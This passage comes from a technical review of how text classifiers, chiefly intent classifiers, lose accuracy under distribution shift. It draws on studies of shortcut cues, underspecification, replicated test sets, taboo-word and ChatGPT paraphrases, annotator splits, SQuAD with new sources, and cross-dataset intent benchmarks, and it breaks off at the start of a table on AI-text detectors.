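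The amount of training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs *L* bits to write down, plus an average of *D* extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so with *N* examples the total is *L* + *N* · *D*. A simple cue has a small *L*, so it wins when *N* is small. A more complex but more accurate rule overtakes it at

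*N* = (*L*_rule − *L*_cue) / (*D*_cue − *D*_rule)

If the rule took 10,000 more bits to write down but saved 0.1 bits per example, it would give a shorter total description once there were more than 100,000 examples. With still more data, the shortest description may come from an even more complex solution that identifies each example's source and uses cues specific to that source. Such a solution can fail on a new source. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features much as the theory predicted.

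If a network must use either A or B, this theory predicts that it will use the cue, however large *N* gets. Both are wrong on 2% of *P*, so their predictions take the same number of bits, the denominator is zero, and the cue is favoured because it is simpler. In practice a network can combine the two, and the combination predicts *P* better than either alone because it can give a label a probability close to 1 when they agree. When they conflict, nothing in *P* favours one over the other.

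Other theoretical work disagrees about whether a classifier usually comes to rely on the cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of SGD on small batches favours the features that are always correct. This need not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, who also used SGD, because their proof needs very large batches, which remove most of the randomness, and the game-theoretic result assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features. Which training method works better can also depend on the cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns features more evenly, on digit images with a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. So a cue that is frequent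 and easy to learn is a serious risk, but its presence doesn't prove that a given classifier relies on it.

### Many solutions with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from *P*. The classifiers between A and B are an example. Since their test scores are so close, which one the procedure returns may depend on details that nobody thought about, such as the random seed.

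They contrast this with *structural* failures, in which the best possible classifier for *P* has to use the misleading feature. One of their examples is a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink carried information that might not have been visible in the lesion itself. In the alarm example, if some messages were so ambiguous that no reader could exceed 97%, A would be the better classifier for *P*, and selecting for accuracy on *P* would favour it. Retraining should produce much the same defect each time if the failure is structural, whereas with underspecification some runs should do much better than others on the new data, despite having the same test score.

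D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seeds. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning, the 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and those of human raters. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women, by comparing its scores for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its scores for the same pairs with "a man" in place of "a woman". The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and was only weakly related to a model's test score.

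On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. D'Amour and colleagues also found that runs with nearly the same score on MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark, diverged on a test called HANS.

These models date from 2020, and sentence similarity isn't classification, so the numbers don't transfer to a current intent classifier. The experiment does show that models with the same architecture, training data and procedure can differ in their results on new data. A poor result on new data from a single training run may therefore be bad luck, and comparing methods on *Q* requires several runs of each.

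### Three possible causes of a drop

If a classifier scores lower on a new test set than on the old one, a shift from *P* to *Q* is only one possible reason. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set, a sample from *P*, and *S′* the new one, a sample from *Q*. With the signs arranged so that a drop in accuracy is positive,

err_*S′* − err_*S* = (err_*P* − err_*S*) + (err_*Q* − err_*P*) + (err_*S′* − err_*Q*)

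The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*. It arises when researchers choose classifiers by their score on *S*, which makes err_*S* too low. The best-of-three seed on BANKING77 is a small example. The second is the *distribution gap*, the real difference in error between the two sources. The last is the *sampling gap*, the luck of which messages ended up in *S′*. (Recht and colleagues call it the generalisation gap, but it is only sampling error.)

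Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original. Sampling error could explain only about one point. Newer models did not lose more accuracy than older ones, although researchers had had more chances to tune them to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the most likely cause was a difference in distribution between the two test sets.

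That was surprising for a careful copy, and accuracy turned out to depend heavily on which images were chosen. Both projects asked paid workers whether each candidate image showed the object in its label. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool, varying only the share of workers who had to confirm an image. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, although the labels in all three were correct.

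*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then found a flaw in the set that was meant to match the original. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured share who confirmed its label was noisy. Because the pool contained many doubtful images, an image that ten workers rated highly was often worse than its rating. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average confirmation rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

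Even with the correction, the rest of the drop came from real mistakes, but the models made them on images that were harder than anyone had intended. Intent datasets such as SNIPS also depend on workers' approval, so a replication with slightly different approval rules could change the scores even if the people writing the messages stayed the same.

### When the labels follow another rule

Everything so far assumes that each message has the same correct intent in both sources. Under concept shift, some messages don't, so a classifier can be marked wrong for applying the rule it learned in training. Let δ be the share of messages in *Q* that the labelling rules of *P* and *Q* label differently. A classifier that reproduced *P*'s rule perfectly would have an error of δ on *Q*. If it departed from *P*'s rule on a share *e* of the messages in *Q*, its error would be between δ − *e* (or 0, if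 *e* is larger than δ) and δ + *e*.

With δ at 10%, classifier B would score between 88% and 92% on *Q*. With δ at 40%, it would score between 58% and 62%, about the same as A did after the covariate shift. But improving B's ability to interpret text wouldn't help, while training it on a few examples labelled by the new rule might.

A large *W* can't account for this kind of error. If "play space invaders please" has the label "music" in *P* and "game" in *Q*, then the message never appears in *P* with the label it has in *Q*, and the ratio for that pair is infinite. General bounds therefore have a separate term for such errors. The bound in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) adds the error on the original source, the expected difference between the two labelling rules, and a measure of the distance between the two input distributions. To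 find out which of the last two caused a drop, researchers can relabel a sample of *Q* by the old rule, score the classifier again, and attribute any points it recovers to the labels.

### What theory can't supply

If someone knew *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) for every message, the old test set would be enough to predict accuracy on *Q* under covariate shift. The method, *importance weighting*, multiplies each message's count by this ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the alarm example, A's 90 errors out of 4,500 would each count 20 times, for a total of 1,800, or 40%. B's errors would still total about 90, or 2%, which is correct.

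*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), however, says that the true ratio is unknown in practice, and that when the sources are very different, the weights fluctuate so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. Even in the alarm example, about 36 of B's 90 weighted errors come from only two messages.

More training data from *P* doesn't reveal the ratio either. Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *Domain adaptation*, asked whether the quantity of data could compensate for its quality. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which no number of labelled examples from the original source can replace a sample from the new one, even with a limit on how much the frequencies differ.

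Pagnoni and colleagues are more optimistic, because a low enough error on *P* guarantees a low error on *Q* if *W* is finite. But with a *W* of 20, a classifier would need 99.9% accuracy on *P* to guarantee 98% on *Q*. No recorded score on CLINC150 is that high, and nobody could confirm such a score on a benchmark with as many wrong labels as ATIS.

The 60% in the alarm example is invented. If the word "set" agreed with the intent in 97% of real messages, *W* would be 1.5 and A would lose only one point. No theorem determines which figure better reflects the difference between paid writers and real users, so someone has to collect messages from *Q* and label them. Labelling 200 would measure A's accuracy on *Q* to within about seven points, which is enough to expose a problem as large as the one in the example.

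## Experiments that change only how the data are collected

Two datasets from different teams usually differ in their writers, instructions, filters and labelling rules, so a drop in accuracy between them could come from any of these. To isolate one cause, some researchers have kept the task and the labels the same and changed one part of the construction method. In one such experiment, two classifiers with nearly the same score on ordinary test messages were 14 points apart on messages from writers who had to avoid the most obvious words.

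### Banning the obvious words

Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, ran that experiment on banking queries with ten intents, such as asking for a balance or for opening hours. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote five paraphrases of each query they received. The researchers then trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight for each intent. Excluding rare words, they banned the three highest-weighted words for each intent as "taboo" words in the second round, and three more in the third.

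One intent was a request for a routing number, the code that identifies an American bank. After the first round, workers were banned from using "routing", "number" and "help" for this intent, and they wrote paraphrases such as "what is my bank's rtn". The next round also banned "rtn", and one worker wrote "what are my banks aba digits".

For comparison, the researchers also ran the second and third rounds with no banned words. They checked all the paraphrases by hand to make sure that the meaning had survived, so the labels should be right in both versions. They then trained classifiers on each version and tested them on both, using test messages only from the last two rounds:

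| Classifier | Training paraphrases | Accuracy on ordinary paraphrases | Accuracy on taboo paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| BERT | Taboo | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| SVM | Ordinary | 98.3% | 58.9% |
| SVM | Taboo | 97.5% | 94.9% |

The two BERT classifiers are a real counterpart to the invented alarm classifiers that tied at 98%. Anyone choosing between them by the ordinary test would have picked the one that did much worse on the taboo paraphrases. The SVM, whose only input is which words a message contains, lost 39 points. Classifiers trained on taboo paraphrases did nearly as well on ordinary paraphrases as those trained on ordinary ones, partly because both training sets included the first round, which had no banned words.

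Larson and colleagues chose the taboo words because a classifier relied on them, so their test removes the cues that a classifier learns from ordinary training. Real customers can say "routing number", so 83.6% is not an estimate of BERT's accuracy on their messages. But accuracy fell by about as much on a third version of the data, which had no banned words. For this version, the researchers picked the most unusual paraphrases from each round and had workers paraphrase those in the next. After training on ordinary paraphrases, BERT scored 83.2% on the results.

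Training on one kind of paraphrase gave limited help with another. BERT scored 89.7% on outlier-based paraphrases after training on taboo ones, but only 80.9% on taboo paraphrases after training on outlier-based ones, slightly worse than with ordinary training. When trained on a mixture of all three kinds, no larger than the other training sets, it scored at least 97.6% on each.

The researchers also used taboo words to make harder test sets for five existing benchmarks, one of them a Facebook dataset of questions about routes and traffic. Workers paraphrased a sample of each benchmark's own test messages, at first freely and then with two, four and six banned words. BERT, trained on the benchmarks' original training data, scored as follows:

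| Benchmark | No banned words | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 88.2% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| SNIPS | 96.9% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| CLINC150 | 93.7% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Facebook | 77.4% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| HWU64 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 76.5% |

Each row uses the same sampled messages, so the drops don't come from a different mix of intents. Scores on SNIPS fell by less than four points, probably because its seven intents are so easy to tell apart that a classifier doesn't need any particular word.

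Some of the loss on the other benchmarks may come from paraphrases that no longer clearly fit their labels. With "fraud" and "fraudulent" banned, a worker turned "this charge is bs" into "this charge is a mistake". BERT classified the original correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, but a mistaken charge need not be fraud, and a human reader might have made the same choice. Larson and colleagues noticed that paraphrases sometimes became odder as the list of banned words grew, and suggested that banning two words might be enough, a setting in which BERT still lost 13 points on CLINC150.

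### ChatGPT in place of the workers

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated the collection with ChatGPT in place of the workers. In May 2023 they gave its GPT-3.5 version the same starting sentences and taboo words as the workers, and the collection cost about one six-hundredth as much. One of the researchers read all of ChatGPT's paraphrases and judged every one valid.

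ChatGPT's ordinary paraphrases of the banking queries contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers'. Unlike the workers, ChatGPT avoided slang and bad grammar and never swapped "NY" for "New York". About 5% of its paraphrases were oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" for a customer looking for a bank.

Cegin and colleagues then compared three sources of training data for each of the five benchmarks: its original messages, the workers' paraphrases and ChatGPT's paraphrases. Both sets of paraphrases included some written under bans. BERT's accuracy on 40 of the intents in CLINC150, averaged over ten runs, was:

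| Training data | Original messages | Workers' paraphrases | ChatGPT's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 96.5% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| Workers' paraphrases | 95.4% | 96.8% | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases | 98.1% | 94.0% | 99.2% |

The first two classifiers differ by about one point on the original messages, but by 14 on the workers' paraphrases and 9 on ChatGPT's. The pattern from the banking queries therefore also holds on a well-known benchmark. Training on the more varied paraphrases lowered scores on the original messages little or not at all, while a classifier trained on the original messages did much worse on the paraphrases.

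Training on ChatGPT's paraphrases even gave a higher score on the original messages than training on the original data. This result may overstate the benefit of the paraphrases, because the sentences ChatGPT paraphrased came from the benchmark's test set. The researchers left those sentences out of the evaluation, but the rest of the test set may resemble them. Cegin and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's training data may have included these benchmarks.

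The drop on ATIS is larger but harder to interpret. After training on the original messages, BERT scored 99.9% on original messages and 65.8% on the workers' paraphrases. However, most original ATIS messages share one intent, while the paraphrases are spread more evenly over the intents. A classifier that predicted the common intent too often would therefore score lower on the paraphrases even if the wording stayed the same. CLINC150 has similar numbers of messages for each intent, so its drops are better evidence about the effect of wording.

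Banning words helps less when language models write the training data than when people do. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), Cegin, Pecher and colleagues had five language models paraphrase messages from six datasets, which gave 30 combinations of model and dataset. Banning words enlarged the vocabulary in all 30, but not by a statistically significant amount. BERT trained on these paraphrases did significantly better than with plain paraphrasing in one combination and significantly worse in three, so a larger vocabulary in the training data doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Showing the language models some of their own unusual paraphrases as hints worked better, especially when the classifier was the larger Mistral-7B, which improved significantly in 14 combinations.

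### Training data written from scratch

ChatGPT had a real message to start from each time. Language models can also write training data from little more than the name of a category, and the results are then often much worse. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, had GPT-4 and two smaller models write messages for four tasks in eight languages. The prompt gave the models the kind of text, the task and the category, but no examples from the dataset. The researchers trained three classifiers on either these synthetic messages or a similar number of real ones (about twice as many synthetic ones for the Bible task), and tested all of them on real messages. The English accuracies with real and then synthetic training data were:

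| Task | Categories | Logistic regression | BERT | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 65% → 59% | 65% → 52% | 58% → 51% |
| Topics of Bible sentences | 6 | 74% → 54% | 77% → 51% | 69% → 33% |
| Domains in MASSIVE | 18 | 90% → 74% | 90% → 54% | 94% → 77% |
| Intents in MASSIVE | 60 | 87% → 58% | 88% → 43% | 89% → 62% |

Sentiment suffered least, although the classifiers got at most 65% of tweets right with real data, so they had less accuracy to lose. The two MASSIVE rows are more informative because Vajjala and Shimangaud used the same synthetic messages for both and only changed the labels from 60 intents to 18 broader domains. With real training data, the two tasks were about equally hard. With synthetic data, all three classifiers lost about 10 points more on the intents than on the domains. The synthetic messages probably did not follow the distinctions that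 the MASSIVE annotators had drawn between similar intents. Unnatural style can't easily explain the difference, since the style was identical in both tasks.

That would also help explain why ChatGPT's paraphrases worked so well on CLINC150. A paraphrase of a real message keeps the original's label, which reflects the annotators' decision if the case was borderline. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including their datasets and language models. Vajjala and Shimangaud also used a single prompt and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

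*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) also reports better results with human data. The encoder RoBERTa-large was trained to rate reviews on a five-point scale, using either human reviews or the same number of reviews written by a language model. With human training data, it scored 58.1% on reviews from the same dataset and 57.1% on Yelp reviews. With data from each of four language models, it scored 38% to 43% on the first test and 38% to 44% on the second. The human-trained classifier's score was only one percentage point lower on Yelp, so a change of source doesn't always lower performance much.

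*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that synthetic examples can match human-labelled ones when data are very scarce, but that adding more soon stops helping because they are too alike. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that, on two dialogue datasets, intent classifiers trained on synthetic data reached 86% to 93% of the accuracy of those trained on human-annotated data. Leaving style variation out of the synthetic data hurt performance more on the dataset from a real application than on the academic one.

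Style also depends on whom people think they are writing to. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to a chatbot, using a language model to score them. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar. Zhang and Yu then fine-tuned Mistral-7B to identify intents from 13,000 messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They repeated this with rewritten versions of the same training messages:

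| Training messages | Change in accuracy, relative to the originals |
|---|---|
| Rewritten in a terse, blunt style | −2.6% |
| Rewritten in a polite, elaborate style | −1.8% |
| Originals and both rewrites together | +2.9% |

The terse rewrites were meant to imitate how people write to chatbots, but they made the classifier worse at classifying such messages. Variety seems to have mattered more than matching the expected style, although the combined set was also three times as large. These effects are far smaller than those of the taboo words. The milder shift in style or the newer classifier could explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate the two. To protect private data, Zhang and Yu published only relative changes, so the accuracy lost by moving from human agents to chatbots is unknown.

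### Test items from unfamiliar writers

The choice of writers can affect a score even when the instructions and text sources stay the same. A small group of workers often writes most of a dataset, and a random split puts the same people's writing into both the training and the test data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) measured how BERT performs on text from writers who did not contribute to the training data, using three datasets in which workers wrote the texts. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers received a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

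BERT could often recognise the writers. Its F1 score at identifying who wrote a question was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers. In OpenBookQA, one person had written 24% of the questions, and BERT recognised them with an F1 of 0.8. Its scores for the MNLI workers were all below 0.5. Telling BERT who had written each item also raised its accuracy on the task itself, by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and by less than two points on the other datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

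Geva and colleagues then picked five groups of five less productive workers from each dataset. They held out each group's items for testing, trained on everyone else's, and compared the accuracy with that of a random split of the same size:

| Dataset | Workers | Items | Change for the five groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
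| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The OpenBookQA test groups had only about 44 to 131 questions each, and results varied widely between repeated runs. But scores on all five groups were much lower than on a random split, which is unlikely to be chance. The other two datasets don't show a consistent drop.

A classifier could also do badly on a held-out group of writers because their items are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's items into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. If the items were simply hard, this should hardly help. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences there probably came from difficulty. The rise could partly reflect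 shared topics as well as personal writing style, but either way a random split gives the classifier an advantage it wouldn't have with new writers.

CLINC150 is split by worker, which removes this advantage for in-scope messages. For datasets with random splits, the risk depends on how many people wrote the examples and how unevenly they shared the work. The experiment provides little evidence about saturated benchmarks, because BERT answered only about half of the OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA questions correctly on the ordinary splits.

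### The same procedure with new source texts

The most careful of these experiments concerns question answering. SQuAD, released in 2016, is a set of Wikipedia passages with questions that crowd workers wrote about them. A model has to find the answer in the passage, and its F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and the workers' answers. By 2020 researchers had competed for years on the same test set. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested whether models' high scores would hold on new data.

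The researchers built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. For the first, they drew new articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages that the SQuAD team had used, in the versions online in mid-2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave workers the same task page, instructions, time and inflation-adjusted pay. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on all four sets. To check whether the questions had become harder for people, they also answered about 1,000 from each set themselves, after practising on 500 from the training data.

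| Source of the new passages | Average drop across models (F1 points) | Drop for BERT-large | Drop for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

Repeating the procedure on Wikipedia changed the scores very little, unlike the first attempt to replicate ImageNet. This is strong evidence that researchers had not overfitted to the SQuAD test set through repeated use. In the three-part decomposition of a drop, both the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap were small. Each extra point on the old test came with about 0.92 points on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the new scores should have levelled off as the old ones rose, and the newest models should have lost far more than the older ones. The top model, XLNet, did lose 2.7 points while the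 older BiDAF lost 0.7, but humans also lost 2.7, which tuning to the test set cannot explain.

Some of what the models had learned about answering questions on Wikipedia therefore did not carry over to Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Harder questions or worse labels can explain only a small part of the drops on Reddit and Amazon, because the workers' task was the same and humans lost only about three points.

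The drops can't be assumed to be the same size in intent classification, where the input is usually one short message instead of a long passage and a question. The models also date from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers chose which sources to try. If they had stopped at the New York Times, the average drop would have looked modest.

Miller and colleagues tried to find out why the Reddit and Amazon questions were so much harder for the models. They sorted the questions by type of answer, by how much the structure of the question differed from that of the answer sentence, and by the reasoning required. For example, about 20% of the Reddit questions needed world knowledge to match different wordings, compared with 8% in SQuAD. For each feature, they calculated how much a model's score would fall if only the mix of questions changed. Answer type and sentence structure explained a small fraction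 of the drops, and reasoning explained almost none. They could attribute the drops to the source of the text, but not to any particular feature of it.

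## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers can save the time and money needed to commission new messages by training a classifier on one existing dataset and testing it on another that shares some of its labels. They have run such tests on intent classifiers and on detectors of AI-written text and malicious prompts. The classifiers scored well on held-out items from the source used in training, and usually much worse on items from other sources. Many of the additional errors came from thresholds that suited only the training source, which led classifiers to reject messages they could have handled or to flag human writing as machine-written.

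### Matching intents across datasets

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, read through the intents of six datasets and grouped those that seemed to mean the same thing. The six were CLINC150, HWU64, MASSIVE, SNIPS, BANKING77 and ROSTD, which contains requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. This produced 16 groups, or *equivalence clusters*. The messages in a cluster can look quite different:

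| Intent | Message from CLINC150 | Message from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm | "tomorrow i would like an alarm for 9 tomorrow" | "wake me up after 2 hours" (ROSTD) |
| Weather | "how does the weather feel" | "should i take my raincoat with me now" (HWU64) |
| Card declined | "how come my credit card isn't working" | "The payment for the card did not go through" (BANKING77) |

The clusters form the basis of two benchmarks. CLINC14-COV takes its training messages and ordinary test messages from CLINC150, and a second test set from the other datasets in each cluster. HWU12-COV has the same design, but uses HWU64 and MASSIVE in place of CLINC150.

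| | CLINC14-COV | HWU12-COV |
|---|---|---|
| Intents | 14 | 12 |
| Training messages | 1,400 | 5,055 |
| In-scope messages, ordinary test | 420 | 1,028 |
| In-scope messages, new-source test | 420 | 1,080 |
| Out-of-scope messages in each test | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The new sources are less varied than the list of datasets suggests. For seven of the 14 intents in CLINC14-COV, the new messages come only from HWU64 and MASSIVE, which share their source text. For seven of the 12 intents in HWU12-COV, the new messages come only from CLINC150.

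Each classifier had to choose an intent or reject the message as out-of-scope. Khosla and Gangadharaiah compared seven ways of doing this on top of BERT. The simplest rejects a message if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the message lies from the training messages. It averages the encoder's numbers over each intent's training messages to get a centre *μ_k*, and for a new message with numbers *h* it computes

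*d_k* = √[(*h* − *μ_k*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ_k*)]

Σ describes how the numbers vary around the centres, so a difference counts for less in a direction where training messages vary widely. The method rejects a message if the nearest centre is too far away. For both methods, the researchers chose the threshold that maximised the sum of in-scope accuracy and the share of out-of-scope messages rejected on a held-back part of the validation data. Another method, DCLOOS, creates artificial out-of-scope examples and trains the classifier to put them in an extra category.

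The table gives F1 scores for the in-scope intents, averaged over the intents and over ten training runs:

| Method | CLINC14-COV, ordinary → new | HWU12-COV, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 88.2 → 71.7 | 87.5 → 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.1 → 71.9 | 92.4 → 84.3 |
| KNN-C (compares nearby training messages) | 92.2 → 69.8 | 92.3 → 83.9 |
| DCLOOS | 92.2 → 57.6 | 93.7 → 80.1 |

On CLINC14-COV, DCLOOS lost almost 35 points when tested on the new sources, while the other three methods lost 18 to 21. The ordinary test did not reveal this weakness. DCLOOS tied for the highest score there on CLINC14-COV and had the highest score on HWU12-COV, but it came last on the new sources in both. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa hardly helped, as the Mahalanobis method still fell from 92.2 to 72.1 on CLINC14-COV.

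### A gap that disappears with less training data

Khosla and Gangadharaiah also trained on only five or ten messages per intent. The Mahalanobis method's in-scope F1 scores were:

| Training messages per intent | CLINC14-COV, ordinary → new | HWU12-COV, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.5 → 67.0 | 73.1 → 73.1 |
| 10 | 86.0 → 70.2 | 82.9 → 81.9 |
| All | 92.1 → 71.9 | 92.4 → 84.3 |

On HWU12-COV the gap is almost absent in the first two rows. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that training on few examples might make a classifier more robust because it overfits less. But the scores on new sources still rose with more training data. Going from ten messages per intent to the full set added 9.5 points on the ordinary HWU12-COV test and 2.4 on the new-source test, so most of what the classifier learned from the extra data was useful only on its own source.

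A gap of zero is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the two test sets may not be equally hard. With five examples per intent, the classifier scored 83.5 on CLINC150's own messages and 73.1 on those from HWU64 and MASSIVE. The intents differ somewhat between the two benchmarks, but CLINC150's messages may simply be easier. If so, a classifier trained on HWU64 and tested on CLINC150 could lose accuracy because the wording is unfamiliar and gain about as much because the messages are easier. A classifier trained on CLINC150 and tested on HWU64 would lose accuracy for both reasons, which might partly explain why CLINC14-COV has the larger drops.

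### The cost of being able to reject

Khosla and Gangadharaiah then looked at one run of the Mahalanobis method on CLINC14-COV with and without the option to reject messages. When the test contained only in-scope messages and the classifier had to pick one of the 14 intents, it did well on most intents even though the messages came from new sources. It got 2 of the 30 "date" messages wrong in that test, but 24 wrong when it could also reject messages.

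The classifier chooses the right intent if the message is closer to that intent's centre than to the other 13. To accept the message, it also requires the distance to that centre to be below a threshold set using messages from the old source. An unusually worded request can therefore be closest to the right centre but still be rejected because it is too far away.

The averages over all ten runs fit this explanation. Both CLINC14-COV tests contain the same 1,000 out-of-scope messages, and a given classifier treats them the same way both times, so any difference in accuracy must come from the in-scope messages. The Mahalanobis method's accuracy on all 1,420 messages fell from 95.2% to 86.9%, which is about 118 more errors, or 28% of the 420 in-scope messages. Its F1 score for the out-of-scope category fell from 96.7 to 91.4. Only additional wrong rejections of in-scope messages can have lowered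 that score, and a drop of that size takes about 110 to 120 of them. Nearly all of the extra errors were therefore rejections, not confusions between intents. The same calculation for DCLOOS gives about 178 extra errors, again nearly all rejections.

The problem looks easier to fix than a 20-point drop suggests, because a looser threshold would recover some of the rejected messages. However, it would also accept more messages that really are out-of-scope, and choosing a good threshold would require labelled messages from the new source.

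### Whether the matched labels mean the same thing

Khosla and Gangadharaiah treat the change of source as a covariate shift, which assumes that the intents in a cluster follow the same labelling rule. The weather intents in CLINC150 and HWU64 seem to match well. When Larson and Leach added HWU64's weather intent to CLINC150 as a 151st intent and retrained BERT, its accuracy on CLINC150's weather messages fell from 100% to 60%, which suggests that the two intents contain much the same kinds of request.

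Other matches are looser. The cluster pairs CLINC150's "order" intent with HWU64's "takeaway_order". CLINC150's intent includes general shopping, and in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, "will you buy me underpants" is labelled "order". The Hugging Face examples of "takeaway_order" are requests for food, such as "order me the fish risotto from the golden fork". A classifier that learned "order" from CLINC150 may therefore label takeaway requests as a different intent.

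The "date" intent has a similar problem. CLINC150 has separate intents for dates and times, while HWU64 and MASSIVE each have one for both. Khosla and Gangadharaiah put all these intents in one cluster but included only CLINC150's "date" intent in the training data. The new test messages for "date" therefore probably include questions about the time. A classifier that must choose one of 14 intents would probably still pick "date" for these, as the closest option, but one that can reject messages might well reject them. Those rejections would produce the same jump from 2 errors to 24, even though they would be reasonable given the training data.

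Khosla and Gangadharaiah also printed random samples of errors for four intents. In the five for "definition", users ask about a thing, as in "tell me about morel mushrooms", while in CLINC150's own examples they mostly ask what a word means. Some of these five messages may be out of scope by CLINC150's rules, since Larson and colleagues based some of the prompts for its out-of-scope messages on topics from Quora and Wikipedia. But the classifier also got "book a table at a fried chicken restaurant" wrong, which is an error under any reasonable labelling rule. None of the five misclassified messages for "card declined" contains the word "card", which suggests that the classifier relied too heavily on that word.

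Mismatched labels probably explain part of the drop, but not all of it. The 24 "date" errors would make up about a fifth of the 118 extra errors. Even if the classifier had failed on all 90 new messages for "date", "order" and "definition", that would not account for all the extra errors. Having people relabel the 420 new messages by CLINC150's rules would give a better estimate.

### Detectors of AI-written text

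Labels for detecting AI-written text depend less on annotators' judgement, because there is usually a record of whether a person or a program wrote each text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of scientific papers, FAID contains academic writing, MAGE covers ten kinds of text from 27 language models, and MIRAGE covers five kinds from 17 models. Within each benchmark, plain RoBERTa roughly matched or beat the detectors that other researchers had designed for that benchmark or found to perform best on it. On IntelLabs, it caught at least 99.9% of the AI-written reviews while flagging 1% of the human-written ones.

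Shen and colleagues used two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it flags 1% of human texts. In practice the second matters more, because falsely accusing people is costly. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then this detection rate:

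| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
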